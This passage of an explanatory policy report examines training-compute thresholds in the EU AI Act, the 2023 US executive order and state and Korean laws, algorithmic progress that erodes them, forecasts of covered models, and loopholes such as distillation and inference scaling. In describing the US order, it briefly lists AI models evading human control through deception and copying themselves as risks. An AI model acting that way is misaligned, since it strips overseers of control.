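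A modifying firm's duties depend on the original model. If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, the firm documents only its own changes and the data it added. If the original carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and meet the full set of duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

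### Changing and enforcing the European lines

The Commission can change the 10²³ line by rewriting its guidelines. It will base its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold only through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers given to it by the legislature. European Union law also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The words "when necessary" leave the timing to the Commission, which has so far kept the original number.

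The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could have changed the 10²⁵ presumption themselves when they amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but they left it as it was. The amending law postpones the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as biometric identification, and prohibits systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. Its amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving Articles 51 and 52 unchanged, and it does not change Annex XIII.

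The omnibus restates the terms on which the Commission can amend the threshold. The power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either of them can revoke it at any time. Amending the threshold this way is quicker than passing a new law, but either institution can block a particular change within three months, or within six if one of them asks for an extension.

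The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, test models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or recall a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the European market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

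The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The unit that evaluates models has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is too few to examine every model on the European market, which is a practical argument for a threshold that developers can apply to themselves.

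### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a higher compute threshold and imposed a lighter duty, which was to keep the government informed. The order (Executive Office of the President, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report what they were training or planning to train, who held the weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, those reports had to cover biological weapons, flaws in software, attempts to influence events, and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

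These duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined mostly by what they could do. Such a model was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and performed very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples included helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and evading human control through deception. As in Europe, a model with safeguards could still meet the definition.

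A company planning a training run can't tell whether the result will meet a definition like that. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, an interim threshold that later spread into state law.

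The American order closes a small loophole by counting integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Chips can do some of a model's arithmetic on whole numbers, but the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. On a literal reading, a developer that did much of its training on whole numbers would have a lower total under the Act than under the order.

The order set a separate threshold for hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster above it had to report the cluster's location and total computing power, whatever they meant to do with it. The rule covered clusters that were in one data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and were capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is roughly the combined peak speed of 100,000 H100 chips. At 40 percent utilisation, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The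 government could therefore have learned of a site capable of a reportable training run even if nobody reported the run.

The reporting duties ended when the order was revoked in January 2025. A president can issue or withdraw an executive order quickly, whereas the European threshold can change only through the procedure in the Act. The next federal instrument, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, uses a capability test instead of a compute threshold.

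### The lower line for biology

The order also set a line of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general line, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, meaning the strings of letters that stand for DNA or proteins.

A general compute threshold assumes that models trained with similar amounts of compute deserve about the same scrutiny. The drafters set a second threshold because they evidently did not believe this assumption held for biology, where a fairly small specialised model might matter more than a much larger one trained mostly on web pages. Once they accepted that the relation between compute and danger depends on the subject, the 10²⁶ threshold could represent only the risk from models with broad training data, and other fields might need thresholds of their own.

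Setting a separate threshold for each field makes the rule depend on subject matter again, which is what defeated rules about papers. The problem is smaller here, since an inspector can check whether a data set consists of protein sequences. But the word "primarily" creates a new boundary. Suppose a developer had used 10²⁵ operations to train a model on a mixture of 40 percent biological sequences and 60 percent ordinary text. About 4 × 10²⁴ of those operations would have gone to biology, 40 times the lower threshold, yet the developer would have had nothing to report under either threshold.

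The same approach would also be hard to extend to hacking, because biology is unusual in having training data that is easy to recognise. Developers train general language models on large amounts of computer code because customers want help with programming, and no distinct type of data marks out a model that is good at breaking into systems.

European law has no equivalent of the lower line. A model that produces only protein sequences doesn't generate language, images or video, so even at 10²⁴ FLOP it fails the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, as a weather model does. The Commission couldn't designate it either, because it can designate only general-purpose models. Both regimes use 10²³ FLOP, but in Europe that threshold brings in versatile models and leaves out most specialised ones, while in the American order it applied to one kind of specialised model.

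### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, but only if the computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors, and avoid releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figures.

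By the earlier calculation for H100 chips, 10²⁶ operations cost about $130 million, so a run that met the compute condition would also have met the cost condition. But if computation had kept getting cheaper at its usual pace, $100 million would have bought about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations after two years, and the cost condition would have become the stricter one. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold in dollars raises the amount of compute a developer can use before the law applies, without any official having to act. That spares smaller companies, but it would also exempt models at least as capable as the ones the bill was written for.

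Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The federal order had addressed this concern only in biology, through a separate threshold for biological models.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold, drops the cost condition and requires much less of developers. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers above a revenue threshold must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic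 risks. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Only the legislature can change the compute threshold, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027.

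| | SB 1047, California | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Cost of that compute | More than $100 million | No condition | More than $100 million |
| Models made from other models | Fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing more than $10 million | Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total | Distillation from a frontier model, costing more than $5 million |
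| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed with amendments, in force from January 2027 |

The three texts differ mainly in how they treat models made from other models. The European count for a distilled model leaves out the training of the stronger model it learned from, so the total may be low even if the distilled model has learned much of what the stronger one could do. The New York legislature's 2025 text covered a distilled model because of what it came from, provided the distillation cost more than $5 million. This rule gets closer to the concern about capability, but it depends on the model's origin, which an outsider may find harder to check than a compute total.

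SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run, which works well when one company does both. The law is less clear when a small firm buys or downloads a model already above 10²⁶ operations and trains it a little further. The European one-third rule is clearer in that case.

Illinois has since enacted a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The study argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

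The American laws also begin to apply to a developer at a different stage from the European one. In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the largest developers must send the state summaries of the risks from using such models internally. In Europe, most duties apply to companies that place a model on the market. The European Commission interprets this to include internal use that is essential to a service for others or that affects people's rights in the Union. Even so, a laboratory that used a model only for its own research could have duties under the Californian law but not the European one.

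### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, imposes safety duties on developers of systems whose cumulative training compute exceeds a level set by presidential decree. The decree sets that level at 10²⁶ FLOP. It also has the science ministry consider how advanced a system is and how serious its risks are, so exceeding the compute level is not enough for a system to qualify. Developers of qualifying systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and report to the ministry.

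The Korean government can change the figure by amending the decree, without returning to the National Assembly. It also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so in December 2026 developers have a legal duty but face little risk of a fine. The Korean design is nearly the reverse of the European one. In Europe, a model above the threshold is covered unless its developer successfully argues that it shouldn't be, and the Commission can also add models below the threshold. In Korea, a model must be above the threshold to be covered, but that alone is not enough.

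### Papers under these laws

None of these duties depends on the content of a research paper. The researcher in the earlier example, who halves the cost of training and publishes the method, has nothing to report under the EU, Californian or South Korean laws, even if somebody later uses the method to train a model that hacks into banks. The lower American threshold for biology came closest to a rule about subject matter, but it applied to the data and the number of operations used to train a model, so a biologist could have published any result without triggering it.

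Where these laws affect publication, they mostly require more of it. California requires its largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the European Union requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. A company could still publish a paper and withhold the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but above the EU's compute thresholds it would have to publish a summary of the training data and, for a model with systemic risk, test the model and be accountable for the results.

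## How published research moves the compute line

When a researcher publishes a method that halves the compute needed to train a model, the paper changes which models the laws cover. A developer who has read it can use 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that used to take 1.6 × 10²⁵, and so stay below the European threshold for systemic risk. Such improvements are frequent, though most are smaller. Together they make up algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed for a given ability, which makes a fixed compute threshold correspond to a higher level of ability each year.

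### The erosion formula

Suppose the compute needed for some fixed ability halves every h months. If the ability takes C₀ operations today, then after t months it will take:

compute needed = C₀ ÷ 2^(t/h)

The usual value for h is about eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. It comes from a 2024 paper in which Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models by date, training compute and performance at predicting text. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises the paper.

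The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 22.6 (2^4.5) in three years. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023 takes about 4.4 × 10²³ in December 2026. A developer who stays just under 10²⁵ FLOP today can have a model that would have taken about 2.3 × 10²⁶ in 2023.

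By the earlier calculation for H100 chips, a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs about $13 million. Better methods alone would cut the cost of training an equally capable model to about $600,000. If computation has also kept getting cheaper at its usual pace, the cost would be nearer $200,000, which a university department or a small company might be able to afford.

The result is very sensitive to the halving time, h. At 14 months, the 2023 ability would still take 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while at 5 months it would take 6.8 × 10²² FLOP, about 25 times less.

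GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show the effect on a smaller scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of doctoral-level science questions.

### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues' data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, so the eight-month figure is a historical rate. Several other estimates are close to it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares it with an estimate for image classification, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how fast the price customers pay to run open-weight models at a given test score has fallen, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement is about threefold a year,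 or a halving every seven and a half months. Because this measures the cost of using models rather than the compute needed to train them, its agreement with the eight-month figure may be partly luck. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on one scale, finds somewhat faster progress.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how governments could restrain AI development, gives much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes training after the main run. It tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each level on a combined index of test scores. That compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels, and by 60-fold in an average that uses the author's own weights.

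Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, has also raised his estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter, he guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year when all stages of training are included, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Researchers at MIT have lower estimates. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay fixed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023.

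| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Compute needed after three years for an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Epoch AI, 2026 guess | 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²² |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

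The last row is hard to believe because it implies that a single H100 could now train a model to match a leading one from late 2023 in about 32 hours, the time the chip takes to perform 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations at 40 percent utilisation. A rate that high may have held for a short time or for some levels of ability, but it is unlikely to have lasted three years. MIRI itself expected about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

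Ho describes the evidence as shoddy. Companies seldom disclose how much compute they used, and a trend line through a handful of models can give absurd results, in one case a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. Developers also tune models for popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Still, nearly every method gives an improvement of several times a year. Even at the lowest rate in the table, many models would have moved under the line by now.

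### Gains that appear only at scale

The erosion formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed recent improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. All of them together made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, the total gain was about 76 times. Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023.

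Gundlach and colleagues think that scale explains most of the gap. They compared the LSTM, a design common before 2017, with the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use, at a range of sizes. The LSTM works through a text one piece at a time, while the Transformer processes a whole passage at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the Transformer's advantage grows to about 350-fold. A change in the recommended split of compute between a larger model and more training text contributes another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements together contribute a factor of only 2.6.

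These results imply that h varies with the amount of compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade's algorithmic progress may have been only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over ten years. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that companies with large budgets have gained far more from new algorithms than small developers have.

Scale dependence protects the European line less than it may seem to. A developer with 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP has far less compute than OpenAI but more than 40 million times the budget at which the gains were only 20-fold. Anyone reproducing an ability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP gets the saving that applies at that scale. Scale dependence is a problem mainly for developers with far less compute than these.

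Developers had already adopted both of the big changes when the EU chose its number, so they can't get those gains again. The measured rate also depends heavily on the starting point. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63 percent more efficient each year relative to the LSTM, but stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout. A rate measured from 2012 may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a line drawn in 2023 has eroded. But MIRI's figures come entirely from models released since 2023 and still show a fast fall in the compute needed, so some other source of efficiency has probably taken over.

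Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for 2023 budgets are extrapolations over several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test improvements in data or any methods that developers have introduced since 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress so far has favoured large training runs, but adds that a lasting limit on compute might push researchers towards methods that make better use of small ones, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A legal threshold could have a similar but weaker effect, because companies have a reason to look for methods that keep them below 10²⁵ FLOP if crossing it brings audits and possible fines.

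### How much of this comes from papers

Both big changes reached the field through published papers. Google researchers described the Transformer in 2017, and in 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected advice on model size that OpenAI had published two years earlier. Neither paper was about anything dangerous, so a rule on dangerous content would not have covered either.

A rule that restricted papers according to how much compute they save would have done little better. Gundlach and colleagues note that an improvement whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small experiment, and some might look harmful. To apply such a rule in 2017, a reviewer would have had to predict results at scales nobody had tried.

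Much of the recent progress may not depend on papers. Ho suggests that better training data might account for most of the gain, though he is not fully convinced that the numbers support this and thinks scale matters too. Companies spend billions on collecting, filtering and generating text and practice tasks, and they rarely share the results. Unlike a secret improvement, which helps only one company, a published one lowers the compute needed by every developer, including those the regulator doesn't know about.

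None of these estimates separates published from secret methods. The 2024 paper also assumes that all laboratories at a given date are equally good at using compute, which Ho concedes is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. So nobody can say how much more slowly the line would move if researchers stopped publishing, though a few published ideas have clearly moved it a long way.

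### More models cross the line

Larger budgets, by contrast, push more models over the line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports growth of about fivefold a year in training compute for the most compute-intensive models. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or five times the European line. By February 2025 the largest was xAI's Grok-3, which took about 46 times the line.

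Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They started with the total compute available for AI and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold and a historical rate of 6.3-fold, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They then assumed that developers would spend 40 percent of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

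Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest usually used about 90 percent of the training compute, and the next tenfold band used about 9 percent. The largest single run could use from 5 to 50 percent. They drew models at random until they had used up the compute in each band, counted those above each line, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the median total at the end of each year, with the 90 percent interval in brackets.

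| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The median forecast for new models above 10²⁵ FLOP also rises every year, from 32 in 2026 to 48 in 2028. Kumar and Manning's model produced intervals that contained all the real counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted it to data from those same years, which makes this a weaker test. The database also leaves out obscure models, so the medians are more likely too low than too high. The number of models that fall under the AI Act could be higher or lower than these medians, since some developers never offer their models in Europe, while some firms that modify a model become providers themselves.

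Epoch AI's list of large models, which runs to about the middle of 2025, fits Kumar and Manning's forecast well. Epoch AI counted 33 disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it could not rule out. The forecast's median was 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, and 33 is almost exactly halfway between them. Only two models on the list, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative.

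Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. Epoch AI's projection for 2027 ranges from 10 models in its more cautious scenario to 80 in its more aggressive one. In May 2025, Epoch AI put the number of models above the lower European line of 10²³ FLOP at 324 or more.

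Outsiders can't count these models precisely, because many developers keep their training compute secret. In those cases, Epoch AI often estimates the compute from test scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which wrongly put the model above the line, since its training had actually used 7.9 × 10²⁴. Algorithmic progress makes such estimates harder, because a high score is no longer a sign that the developer used a lot of compute.

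### Raising, lowering or tying the line

Models below a fixed compute threshold can do more each year, while many of the models above it fall further behind the most advanced ones. The threshold should therefore come down if the law is meant to cover models with a dangerous level of ability, but go up if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models.

Raising the line is the simplest way to reduce the work. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommended moving the European line to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. By Kumar and Manning's medians, this would reduce the number of models above the line at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, 23 would fall below the new line. The Commission's small evaluation staff would have less to do, and many developers would avoid the cost of evaluations and incident reports.

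Raising the line to 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt models with abilities that lawmakers once considered dangerous enough to regulate. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so the original line of 10²⁵ would have covered it. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a developer in December 2026 could stay just below the new line with a model that would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the methods of 2023, about a hundred times as much as GPT-4. That is 230 times the original line, with a factor of ten coming from the higher threshold and a factor of 23 from better methods.

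This might be acceptable. Lawmakers in 2023 had little experience with models like GPT-4 and may have been too cautious. But the case for releasing such models from regulation has to rest on evidence about what they can do and what harm they have caused, because the number of models above the line reflects only the regulator's workload. Kumar and Manning also suggest that governments could keep more models in scope by hiring more staff and lightening the duties for less risky models.

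Lowering the line would keep the regulated level of ability constant. The formula gives a new threshold of about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP in December 2026 and roughly a third of that a year later. This would burden small companies and universities, which the present line mostly exempts. A regulator would also have to choose a value for h, and the 95 percent interval in the 2024 paper allows any threshold from 6.8 × 10²² to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

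*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a stricter regime in which governments prohibit training above a compute threshold. As methods improve, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible eventually, for example if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. The plan therefore also limits research that lowers the compute required, which would bring back the problem of deciding which papers to restrict.

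The third option is to tie the line to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning studied a rule that covers every new model within a factor of ten of the largest. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals together spanning 6 to 35. A narrower band, within about a factor of three, would cover 6 to 8 a year. A regulator could plan its staffing around these forecasts, and the law would not need revising as training runs grew.

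However, one company's training run would then determine whether another company has duties. Before Grok-3, the largest known run was Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a factor-of-ten rule would have put the line at 5 × 10²⁴. Grok-3 would have moved it to 4.6 × 10²⁵. A company that had trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have lost its duties when the line moved, although its model would have been just as capable and easy to misuse as before. Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may keep secret.

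A line tied to the largest training run also loosens fastest. If that run grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, the capability a model can have without being regulated rises each year by as much as a 14-fold increase in compute would have raised it under the old methods. With a fixed line, the equivalent increase in compute is 2.8-fold. Kumar and Manning accept that their rule makes sense only if a model's risk depends partly on how it compares with the most advanced models, not just on the amount of compute used to train it.

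Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that an expert panel give models a broad set of capability tests and adjust the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level with less compute than before. They don't trust such tests as the main trigger, because tests can't reveal dangers nobody has thought of, but they consider them good enough for adjusting the threshold if the panel leaves a wide safety margin. This addresses the threshold's erosion more directly than a fixed schedule would, but the regulator would have to measure capability regularly.

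### The dispute over the European figure

The governments that pressed the European Commission to change the line wanted it raised. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) describes a document in which France asked for a new threshold before the duties began to apply that August. Germany had joined France by July, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), and both countries wanted to ease the burden on local firms. France had a clear interest in a higher line. Epoch AI estimates that two models from the Paris company Mistral took 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a line at 10²⁶ would have exempted both.

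Some researchers also supported a revision, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. They wanted it combined with a way for developers to contest their classification.

The AI Act doesn't settle whether the compute line should move up or down. It names two developments as grounds for an amendment. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the line, while more efficient hardware lets more developers afford 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a reason to raise it. The Act's aim of keeping up with the state of the art favours raising the line, since the most advanced models now use far more compute than in 2023. But someone mainly worried about what a model could help a criminal do would see the same developments as a reason to lower it.

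The Commission promised to tell member states about its plans at a meeting in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list. That order seems backwards, because those criteria describe what the threshold is supposed to stand for.

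Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, the Commission still had not committed to updating the line and tens of models were likely to pass it within months. In December 2026, four months after enforcement began, the line is still 10²⁵ FLOP.

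## What a training-compute line misses

Better training methods are only one reason a model can do more than its training compute suggests. A user can give a finished model more computation each time it runs. A developer can train a model on a stronger model's answers. And a model trained on data from a single field may become very capable in that field with comparatively little compute.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) collects estimates for four techniques and proposes a remedy for each. It treats President Biden's order as still in force, so some of the remedies concern the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

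| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a finished model | Detectable improvement once it adds about 15% to the training compute | Count fine-tuning only above 15% |
| Distillation and other reuse of a trained model | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover any model whose teacher is over the line, or lower the line tenfold for such models |
| Expansion, which adds new parameters to a trained model | 20% to 76% less training compute | Lower the line to a half or a fifth of its value for such models |
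| More inference compute | About 100 times less training compute in return for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total |

Developers have reasons to use these techniques other than avoiding the law. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a newsletter commentary, points out that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies affected by export controls already need to save compute, and that a legal threshold gives them one more incentive.

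### More computation when the model runs

A model's training compute stays the same however much computation people use to run it. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 7 × 10¹³ for an answer of 500 tokens. Since late 2024 developers have trained models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps them break a problem into steps and correct mistakes. If the chain runs to 50,000 tokens, the answer takes about a hundred times as much computation. A user can also ask for many answers and keep the best, which works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the results.

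*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives an example from the game of Go. When AlphaGo Zero searched through possible moves before playing, it had a rating of 5,185, far above the low 3,000s of the best human players. Without searching, the same network, with the same training compute, had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional.

For language models, Pistillo and Villalobos rely mainly on a 2023 study that Villalobos wrote with David Atkinson. On most tasks, the gains from more inference level off after a 100- to 1,000-fold increase. They continue longer in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. On one mathematics test, taking ten times as many samples helped as much as using five times more training compute.

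*Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it sampled repeatedly or reasoned at length. These figures are illustrative, though they fit the hundredfold saving for most tasks. In Ord's more generous illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a saving that large is possible only in mathematics and coding, and only with at least ten times more inference than Ord assumes.

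Ruiloba Portilla (2026), then a fellow at MIRI, used published test results to measure the trade-off between training and inference compute in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. To score 70 percent on a set of doctoral-level science questions, the best models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP used 111,300 tokens in total, while the best trained with about 10²⁴ used 1.6 million. Models trained with a tenth of the compute therefore needed about 14 times more tokens. Ruiloba Portilla reports an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, which doesn't match these token counts. The smaller models probably also used less compute per token, in which case inference compute rose by less than the number of tokens did.

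Training compute still mattered a great deal in these results. For any given number of tokens, the best models with more training compute scored higher. In every half-year period, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, though that number has generally grown over time. Ruiloba Portilla also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released together, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI estimates their training compute at 5.5 × 10²³ and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so both are below the European line for systemic risk. The larger model did better on every test. On a test of scientific programming, extra reasoning helped the larger model about five times as much as the smaller one, but on a test of simulated customer service it helped the smaller one more.

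These findings are somewhat reassuring for compute thresholds, but they come mostly from science and mathematics tests, and the training figures for many models are estimates. Ruiloba Portilla also did not examine repeated sampling and filtering, the method behind several of the largest savings that Pistillo and Villalobos report. The plateau may therefore come later for tasks where someone can check each attempt, as is often possible when looking for flaws in software.

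Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that companies may find heavy inference uneconomic because it makes every request more expensive. The expense would do little to stop somebody who needs a single good answer, though it is a real obstacle for a company with millions of customers. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a hundred attempts at a problem, each with 50,000 tokens of reasoning, would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about four hours on one H100 running at 5 percent of its peak speed. Ord makes a similar point about weapons: someone who wants help with only a few tasks doesn't need to run a model at scale, so more models become useful to them.

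### Why regulators can't simply add inference to the total

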